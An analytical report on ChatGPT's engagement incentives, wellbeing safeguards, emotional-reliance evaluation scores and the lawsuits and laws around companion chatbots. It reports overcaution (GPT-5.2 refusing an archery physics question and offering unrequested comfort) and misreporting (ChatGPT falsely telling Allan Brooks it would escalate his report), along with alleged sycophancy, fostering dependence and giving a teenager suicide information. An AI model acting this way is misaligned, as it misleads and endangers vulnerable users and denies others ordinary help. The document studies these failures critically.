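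In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI postponed the launch. In January, it introduced part of what an adult mode would need when it began estimating which users were under 18 and let adults correct a mistake by verifying their age with a selfie. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. OpenAI's release notes up to November 30 record no launch of the mode.

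Sexual conversation would probably have led to long and frequent chats, and possibly subscriptions, so OpenAI's decision to shelve an adult mode is evidence that it will sometimes give up engagement. The decision is weaker evidence that concern for users was the main reason, because an adult mode also threatened the company's reputation and could have exposed minors to sexual material if age checks failed.

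### Would the user be glad of it later?

Useful and manipulative reminders can both bring a user back to ChatGPT. A feature is therefore better judged by whether users would later say they were glad ChatGPT had prompted them than by its effect on use.

In a TechRadar article on follow-up questions, the writer describes how ChatGPT explained heart valve replacement and then offered to cover the patient's experience, the risks, survival rates and famous people who had had the surgery, adding that "there are quite a few". He had already learned enough, but he accepted the last offer and spent half an hour reading about celebrities. He called the time wasted, but someone awaiting the operation might have been very glad of the offer to explain the risks.

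The number of people who accept an offer can therefore mislead OpenAI. Suppose it shows a plain offer to 1,000 people and a teaser to another 1,000, then asks those who accepted how they feel the next day. These numbers are invented:

| | Plain offer | Teaser |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept | 200 | 300 |
| Glad they did | 150 | 120 |
| Not glad they did | 50 | 180 |

The teaser gets 50% more replies but leaves fewer people glad, so whether it does better depends on which of these OpenAI measures. OpenAI would also need a third group that saw no offer to learn whether people missed anything when the answer ended without one.

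A scheduled alert is easier to justify. Someone who asks to be told when registration opens for a child's swimming class has already decided that the interruption is worth it, and would probably be annoyed not to receive it. The same person might not want a daily message saying that registration is still closed. For updates that nobody requested, such as a text from a dot, OpenAI could withhold a random share and later ask the intended recipients whether they would have wanted them.

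The test works best when people can judge the result, such as half an hour spent on celebrity trivia or a place in a swimming class. It works less well for flattery, because people misled by it may still be glad they had the conversation.

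## Wellbeing safeguards and emotional reliance

OpenAI has also built safeguards for people whose use of ChatGPT is harming them. Some of these safeguards could shorten sessions or reduce visits, so they are a test of the company's claim that it does not want people's time for its own sake.

### The break reminder

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI began showing a pop-up during long sessions. In OpenAI's published example, the heading "Just checking in" appears above the question "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither label mentions stopping, and OpenAI did not explain whether "helpful" refers to the reminder or the conversation.

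The only trigger OpenAI has described for the break reminders is a long session, and it has not specified a number of minutes or messages. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* noted that the company had not announced how often the reminders would appear. In *Popups for "can you take a break"*, on OpenAI's community forum, randyjmontana complained of seeing about 100 of them in four hours while switching between ChatGPT, PDFs and PowerPoint. The person who replied thought this might be unintended and knew of no documented setting to turn the reminders off.

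A reminder based on session length interrupts people who are working, as that user was, but may never appear to someone who talks with ChatGPT for 15 minutes every night instead of calling a friend.

OpenAI has published no data on whether the reminders shorten sessions. Counting the people who leave after seeing one would not show this, because someone two hours into a conversation is likely to stop soon anyway. To find out, OpenAI would have to withhold the reminder from a random share of users in long sessions, then compare how long both groups stayed and whether they returned later that day.

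Anthropic says Claude users can instead choose how much time they want to spend with Claude in a day and get a reminder when they reach it, which they can snooze or dismiss. A reminder based on a daily total would reach someone who returns 20 times for ten minutes each. But the reminders are optional, and the people who most need them may not turn them on.

### What counts as emotional reliance

Other safeguards respond to what people write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes emotional reliance as showing signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition does not depend on how long someone uses ChatGPT. Someone who cancels plans with friends to talk with it for 20 minutes might meet it, while a novelist who spends six hours a day editing with ChatGPT would not.

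When ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated how many of them showed such signs in a given week. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People in October 2025 | People now, at the same rate | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |

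These estimates are rough because the signs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and a detector finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, or about 100 people. It would report about 180 cases, more than half of them false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

The true number could also be higher, since people can depend on ChatGPT without writing anything that reveals it. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. But that range covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted those who showed signs of a crisis in a single week.

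The share of messages that show heightened attachment is much smaller than the share of users who show it. If these users sent an average number of messages, only about a fifth of their messages would show it. They probably send more than average, which would make the fraction smaller still. Most of their messages may therefore look ordinary, so a safeguard that checks one message at a time could easily miss the pattern.

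### The claimed fall in bad responses

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, and said the new version broke its guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less often. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI measured the improvement in several ways:

| Method | Older model | Emotional reliance | Psychosis and mania |
|---|---|---|---|
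| Estimate from recent real conversations | GPT-5, August version | About 80% fewer bad responses | 65% fewer |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | 97% acceptable, up from 50% | 92% acceptable, up from 27% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer bad responses | 39% fewer |

The automated grader's results imply that bad responses on emotional reliance fell by about 94%, from 50% to 3%. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, but they compared GPT-5 with a different older model and may have rated different conversations, so the two results aren't exactly comparable. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance, which may have improved GPT-5's scores from the grader more than its ratings from clinicians.

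Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. So although GPT-5's automated score of 97% means it nearly always followed OpenAI's guidelines on this test, an individual clinician might have objected to many more of its answers. The 80% reduction is also hard to interpret without a starting rate, because bad responses could have fallen from 50% of the relevant conversations to 10%, or from 5% to 1%.

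In one of OpenAI's examples of how it wants ChatGPT to respond, a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others. But it also says it can be there "anytime", and ends by asking why conversations with it feel easier. The question might help the user understand their own behavior, and it also invites another message. OpenAI is trying to change what ChatGPT says to emotionally attached users, which may not shorten their conversations.

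### Emotional-reliance scores in later models

OpenAI reports a score for emotional reliance in many of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The score is the share of responses in deliberately difficult conversations that do not break OpenAI's policy. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first scores in October 2025, and the GPT-5.1 card followed in November. *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced a new test in March, which OpenAI used again in its August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

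| Model | October 2025, fixed conversations | November 2025, fixed conversations | March 2026, simulated users | August 2026, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 | – | – |
| GPT-5, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | 0.945 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 0.952 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 0.992 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | – | 0.965 |
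| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | – | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 0.961 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 in October and 0.688 a few weeks later, so the conversations or the grading probably changed.

In the original test, OpenAI gave the model a fixed conversation, usually a long one that already contained bad answers from older models, and graded only its next response. In the newer test, a simulated user reacts to the model's responses, and OpenAI grades each one. The newer test is closer to how dependence might develop, because the model has to respond well throughout the conversation.

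Small differences in the newer score can matter over a long conversation. If failures were independent, a model scoring 0.989 would give 30 replies without a failure about 72% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model scoring 0.961. These figures apply to conversations that OpenAI made difficult on purpose, and real failures probably cluster in some conversations.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol's emotional-reliance score comparable to the previous model's, and saw no increase in bad responses when it tried Sol with real users. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors. Since the large improvement of October 2025, scores have mostly fluctuated within a narrow range.

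Results for voice are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the default voice model for paying users since July with the one it replaced. On test prompts that OpenAI wrote from its own policies, the emotional-reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. On difficult prompts from real users who had agreed to share their audio, it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI says real prompts often include longer histories, more ambiguity and persistent attempts to steer the model. Voice is also the feature where extra hours of use most directly give subscribers a reason to upgrade.

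All these tests grade the model's answers. None measures whether users become less attached to ChatGPT or spend less time with it.

### Teenagers and other protections

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, explains in its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI automatically moves accounts it identifies as under 18 to this version. Parents who link their account can receive notifications. Teenagers without a linked parent have to set Study Hours and Quiet Hours themselves, so the controls most likely to limit their use depend on their own restraint.

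OpenAI encourages teenagers to take breaks during extended use, and trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with them or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. But teenagers can make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. A friendlier tone may make OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence harder to follow, though it does not break the rule.

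In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who leads the organization's AI programs, told Dupré (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026) that parents would expect the product to alert them when a child was in trouble, avoid acting like a friend, and help with learning instead of just doing homework. He said it "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous version in any of these respects.

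OpenAI's own results on dependence are consistent with part of that criticism. On its test for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance in August, compared with 0.937 for the model it replaced, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sol scored noticeably higher than that model on eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra later improved on Sol in every category of this test.

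Most of OpenAI's other safeguards change the response instead of limiting use. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes software that sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to models better able to handle them. The safeguard for voice is stronger because the system can end a conversation in higher-risk cases. OpenAI also formed a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. The council could affect use if OpenAI follows its advice on new features, such as the erotica it was due to consider in late 2025.

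### Outside tests

Outside researchers agree that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but they found weaknesses that matter for heavy users. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. However, it could not recognize harmful patterns over a long conversation.

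The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the 981-person experiment tested GPT-5 with conversations that mimicked mental health crises. It also found a significant improvement, though GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 97% score on emotional reliance, but the lab may have tested GPT-5 before the October update or judged its answers by a different standard.

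On October 23, 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, while crediting its new safety features with "meaningful progress". In November, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated teenagers' use of chatbots for such support "Unacceptable", the worst rating. After testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, Common Sense Media (2025) said the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognize other conditions that affect young people. These ratings are judgments about risk, not measurements of how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers.

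OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong also pointed to "meaningful improvements" in this area. But a model that refuses to give instructions for self-harm after 100 messages could still fail to detect that a user has spent every evening for a month withdrawing from their family.

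One case from May 2025 shows that software could detect some of these patterns. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT convinced a man named Allan Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. At the time, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

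### The caution of GPT-5.2 and the change in GPT-5.3 Instant

Some users found the safer GPT-5 cold. In mid-October 2025, the same month as the Code Orange, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1 Instant in November and found that it gave bad responses 5.5% of the time on the difficult emotional-reliance test, up from 1.4% for the previous model.

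OpenAI said users had found GPT-5.2 Instant overly cautious or "preachy" on sensitive topics, and that its tone could feel "cringe" because it made unwarranted assumptions about their emotions. It used phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." According to Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken*, the tone reportedly led some users to cancel their subscriptions, though the number is unknown.

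OpenAI toned down this caution in GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. In OpenAI's example of a question about a long archery shot, GPT-5.2 first explains at length why it can't help anyone hit a real target, while GPT-5.3 goes straight to the physics. This change corrected a fault, because archery is an ordinary sport and the user had given no sign of wanting to hurt anyone.

Treating ordinary questions as emotional crises was also a fault. OpenAI's estimates for psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and heightened attachment add up to at most 0.09% of messages. If a model offered unrequested comfort in reply to one message in 100, more than nine in ten of those replies would be to messages that showed none of these signs. People who are constantly comforted this way may also learn to ignore it.

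Another example is more ambiguous. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 began by telling them they were "not broken". OpenAI praised GPT-5.3 for leaving out this unrequested comfort, but GPT-5.3's answer was at least as flattering. It told the user that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", whom it described as thoughtful and emotionally deep.

The GPT-5.3 system card suggests that the change cost some safety, though not on dependence:

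| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 0.952 | 0.992 |
| Mental health, simulated users | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 0.920 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.923 | 0.895 |

The emotional-reliance score rose, which supports the view that OpenAI mainly fixed the model's irritating manner. If the company had simply given way to people who wanted a more attached companion, the score would probably have fallen. However, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 had become worse on both self-harm tests. The model also did about 10 percentage points worse on a measure of how it handled possible medical emergencies. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in bad self-harm responses in trials with real users.

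The change therefore looks mostly like a correction, with a small loss of safety that OpenAI accepted to make the product more agreeable. That loss seems avoidable, given the results of later models. In the August 2026 version of the simulated self-harm test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.816 and the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.967, while their scores for emotional reliance were almost identical. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and adds fewer judgmental caveats.

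### What the safeguards cost in use

OpenAI has not published how the safeguards affect session length, return visits or cancellations, so nobody outside the company knows how much they have reduced ChatGPT use. The growth slowdown after GPT-5's launch is not a good measure of their effect, because it had other causes too.

OpenAI's estimates give a rough upper limit on the revenue it could lose from people with heightened attachment, who number about 1.8 million at October 2025's rate. If they were as likely to pay as other users and all left, OpenAI would lose roughly 150,000 subscribers, worth about $190 each, or $29 million a year. If they all paid $20 a month for Plus, the loss would be $432 million a year, a little over 1% of the revenue OpenAI projects for 2026. Both figures assume that the safeguards drive away the whole group, which is very unlikely.

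A tone that annoys everyone could easily cost OpenAI more than safeguards that affect only people who show signs of dependence. If such a tone led 1% of its roughly 100 million paying users to cancel, the company would lose about $190 million a year. OpenAI therefore has little financial reason to resist the targeted safeguards, provided it can identify those people accurately. It has a much stronger reason to remove caution that ordinary users notice, even when some of that caution protects people it fails to identify.

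## Lawsuits and laws on engagement design

OpenAI could lose more than subscriptions over users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Families and state governments are asking courts to hold the company liable for designing ChatGPT to keep people talking, and lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots that act as companions.

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at the age of 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint* on October 22, 2025. It contains the family's current allegations, which they still have to prove.

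The parents say that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about anxiety, loss and thoughts of suicide. They allege that his use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. According to the family, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. They say ChatGPT validated his despair, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide.

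Adam's parents call his death the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". They say GPT-4o's memory feature stored personal details and used them to make replies resonate with him. They also say the chatbot imitated empathy with phrases such as "I'm here for you", won his trust by constantly agreeing with him, and prolonged the conversations by offering to keep talking.

The parents also cite three versions of OpenAI's rules on self-harm:

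- From 2022, the guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for such content.
- In May 2024, the Model Spec said it should let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation".
- In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care, while still forbidding it to encourage or enable self-harm.

The family says OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement. The wording of the rules is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted the model to do, but not of why. A company might also tell a chatbot to stay in the conversation because a flat refusal could leave a desperate person feeling abandoned. Internal messages about the changes would be better evidence of the motive.

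The family's evidence about flattery includes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". However, OpenAI was explaining an update it began to release on April 24, 13 days after Adam died. Earlier versions could be sycophantic too, so the family's claim may still be right, but that admission does not establish it.

Adam's use probably did not make money for OpenAI directly. He paid for Plus from at least January 2025 and, by April, was allegedly having more than 300 chats a day. If each chat was one message that cost 1 cent to answer, use at that rate would cost OpenAI $90 a month, compared with his $20 fee. His family makes a broader commercial argument that emotional reliance helps OpenAI dominate the market, and notes that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. Investors had many other reasons to value the company more highly,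 but this argument fits OpenAI's interest in user growth better than one based on Adam's subscription.

### The legal theories

The family's main claims are for strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, they have to show that ChatGPT was defective, but not that OpenAI was careless. In California, a design is defective if either the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, a jury might weigh the usefulness of ChatGPT's memory feature to someone planning meals against its effect on a distressed teenager. The parents also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users, broke California's unfair competition law and caused a wrongful death.

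In its amended complaint, the family accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages (TIME, 2025). Its lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Evidence that managers put engagement ahead of a known danger could therefore increase the amount OpenAI has to pay.

Besides damages, the parents want a refund of Adam's Plus fees and a court order requiring age verification, parental controls, warnings about dependency and quarterly audits. The order would also require ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about suicide methods. None of these measures would stop OpenAI from setting targets for daily users or choosing models that bring people back more often.

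### OpenAI's defense and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide.

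OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family quoted selected parts of chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

ChatGPT could have urged Adam to seek help 100 times and still made his condition worse in other replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but they do not settle the question, because his family argues that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, not the only one.

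OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would defeat the strict liability claims, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Courts have typically treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. Negligence claims don't depend on that distinction in the same way, so OpenAI could win this argument and still face a trial.

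In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others because they raised similar questions. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. In August the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, and whether ChatGPT counts as a product was still in dispute.

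### Later suits

In their petition to group the cases, other plaintiffs listed the same engagement features as the Raines in almost the same words. The suits describe different people's experiences, but the shared wording is not independent evidence of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that he blames his son's conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. Mathias allegedly began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from the product and introduced most of its current safeguards. The case could therefore test whether newer models and safeguards were adequate.

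On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and its attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Because these suits concern what OpenAI told the public, they give the company a reason to be careful about its promises as well as its design.

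### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025. It ordered OpenAI, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do to protect children.

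In its chatbot inquiry, the FTC used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. The chatbot inquiry is directly relevant to whether OpenAI's revenue rises with engagement, but a public report that combined the companies' answers might reveal little about ChatGPT in particular.

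### Laws on companion chatbots and manipulation

Several laws now limit how a chatbot can deal with its users, though they differ in whom they protect.

| Law | Main rule | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Operators need a protocol for suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must remind known minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Chatbots able to meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
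| New York's AI companion law, since November 2025 | Operators need a similar protocol and must remind users of any age, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | Systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington State's HB 2225, from January 2027 | Operators must prevent manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise | Companion chatbots | The attorney general and private plaintiffs can sue under consumer protection law |
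| The European Union's AI Act, ban on manipulation since February 2025 | Companies may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | AI systems used in the EU | National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue |

California's law probably covers ChatGPT, because many people use it for companionship and its memory can sustain a relationship across conversations. New York's definition depends on what a system is designed to do. OpenAI could argue that New York's law doesn't cover ChatGPT, since Turley described companionship as a side effect he had not wanted to build.

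The three-hour reminder is a weak limit. A minor who used ChatGPT for 3.7 hours a day, as Adam allegedly did by March 2025, would get one reminder if he talked without stopping and might get none if he split the time into two sessions. OpenAI already showed break reminders during long sessions before California passed its law, so this rule probably changed little.

An early draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Washington's law is closer to the removed requirement and directly addresses flattery, but this protection applies only to minors.

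The EU's ban on manipulative AI techniques also protects adults, and a fine of 7% of OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue would be about $2.5 billion. But regulators would have to show both that a technique distorted people's decisions and that significant harm was likely. A daily briefing that someone opens out of habit would rarely meet that standard. A 2024 European Commission review identified addictive design as a gap in consumer law. The Commission has since been working on a Digital Fairness Act that could address ordinary habit-forming features.

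### What liability adds to the price of engagement

If OpenAI paid a hypothetical average of $10 million to settle each of the 33 coordinated suits, the total would be $330 million. That is just under 1% of the revenue it projects for 2026, or about 28 cents for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

The cost would be about $180 a person if OpenAI attributed it only to the roughly 1.8 million people who may show heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. If these people subscribe at the usual rate, OpenAI earns an average of only about $16 a year in subscription revenue from each of them. Settlements of this size would give the company a strong financial reason to protect people it can identify as at risk, but almost no reason to make ChatGPT less habit-forming for everyone else.

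The legal case is clearest for minors, because several laws give them special protection and their families can point to specific warning signs that OpenAI allegedly missed. An adult who opens ChatGPT every morning without needing to, or who comes to expect praise from it, usually has no injury to show a court.

### What the courts could reveal about launches

The Raine complaint gives detailed figures about one person's use, but no return rates or A/B test results. Its most useful evidence about testing comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report. According to the family, GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before launch. The later results show a weakness in the model, but not what managers knew when they released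 it.

In discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's records, plaintiffs could ask for much more:

- how much each GPT-4o update changed return visits in A/B tests, and how much weight managers gave to that result
- the staff discussion of HH's sycophancy before its release
- the reasons for changing the rules on self-harm
- any effect of the October 2025 goal for daily users on later models

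Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that even companies that eventually win product liability cases may face broad demands for records of their design decisions and internal tests. But plaintiffs have to show that the records are relevant to their own cases. HH came out after Adam's death, so OpenAI could resist giving the Raines the HH test results. Allan Brooks, whose suit is in the same group, has a better argument for seeing the results for GG, the version OpenAI restored shortly before his delusional conversations in May 2025.

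Courts have already ordered OpenAI to produce some private records. In April 2026 a judge told it to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of the ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Launch metrics would reveal more about OpenAI's business than one person's logs, and the company would probably ask to keep them confidential. A case could also settle before the public sees the metrics.

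If these records come out, lawyers will compare them with OpenAI's public statements. Evidence that OpenAI rewarded longer sessions after promising not to optimize for time spent would support a claim of deception. In October 2025, Altman wrote that a new version of ChatGPT would act like a friend only if users wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". The Raines quote this statement in their complaint, and the goal for daily users from that same month could conflict with it.
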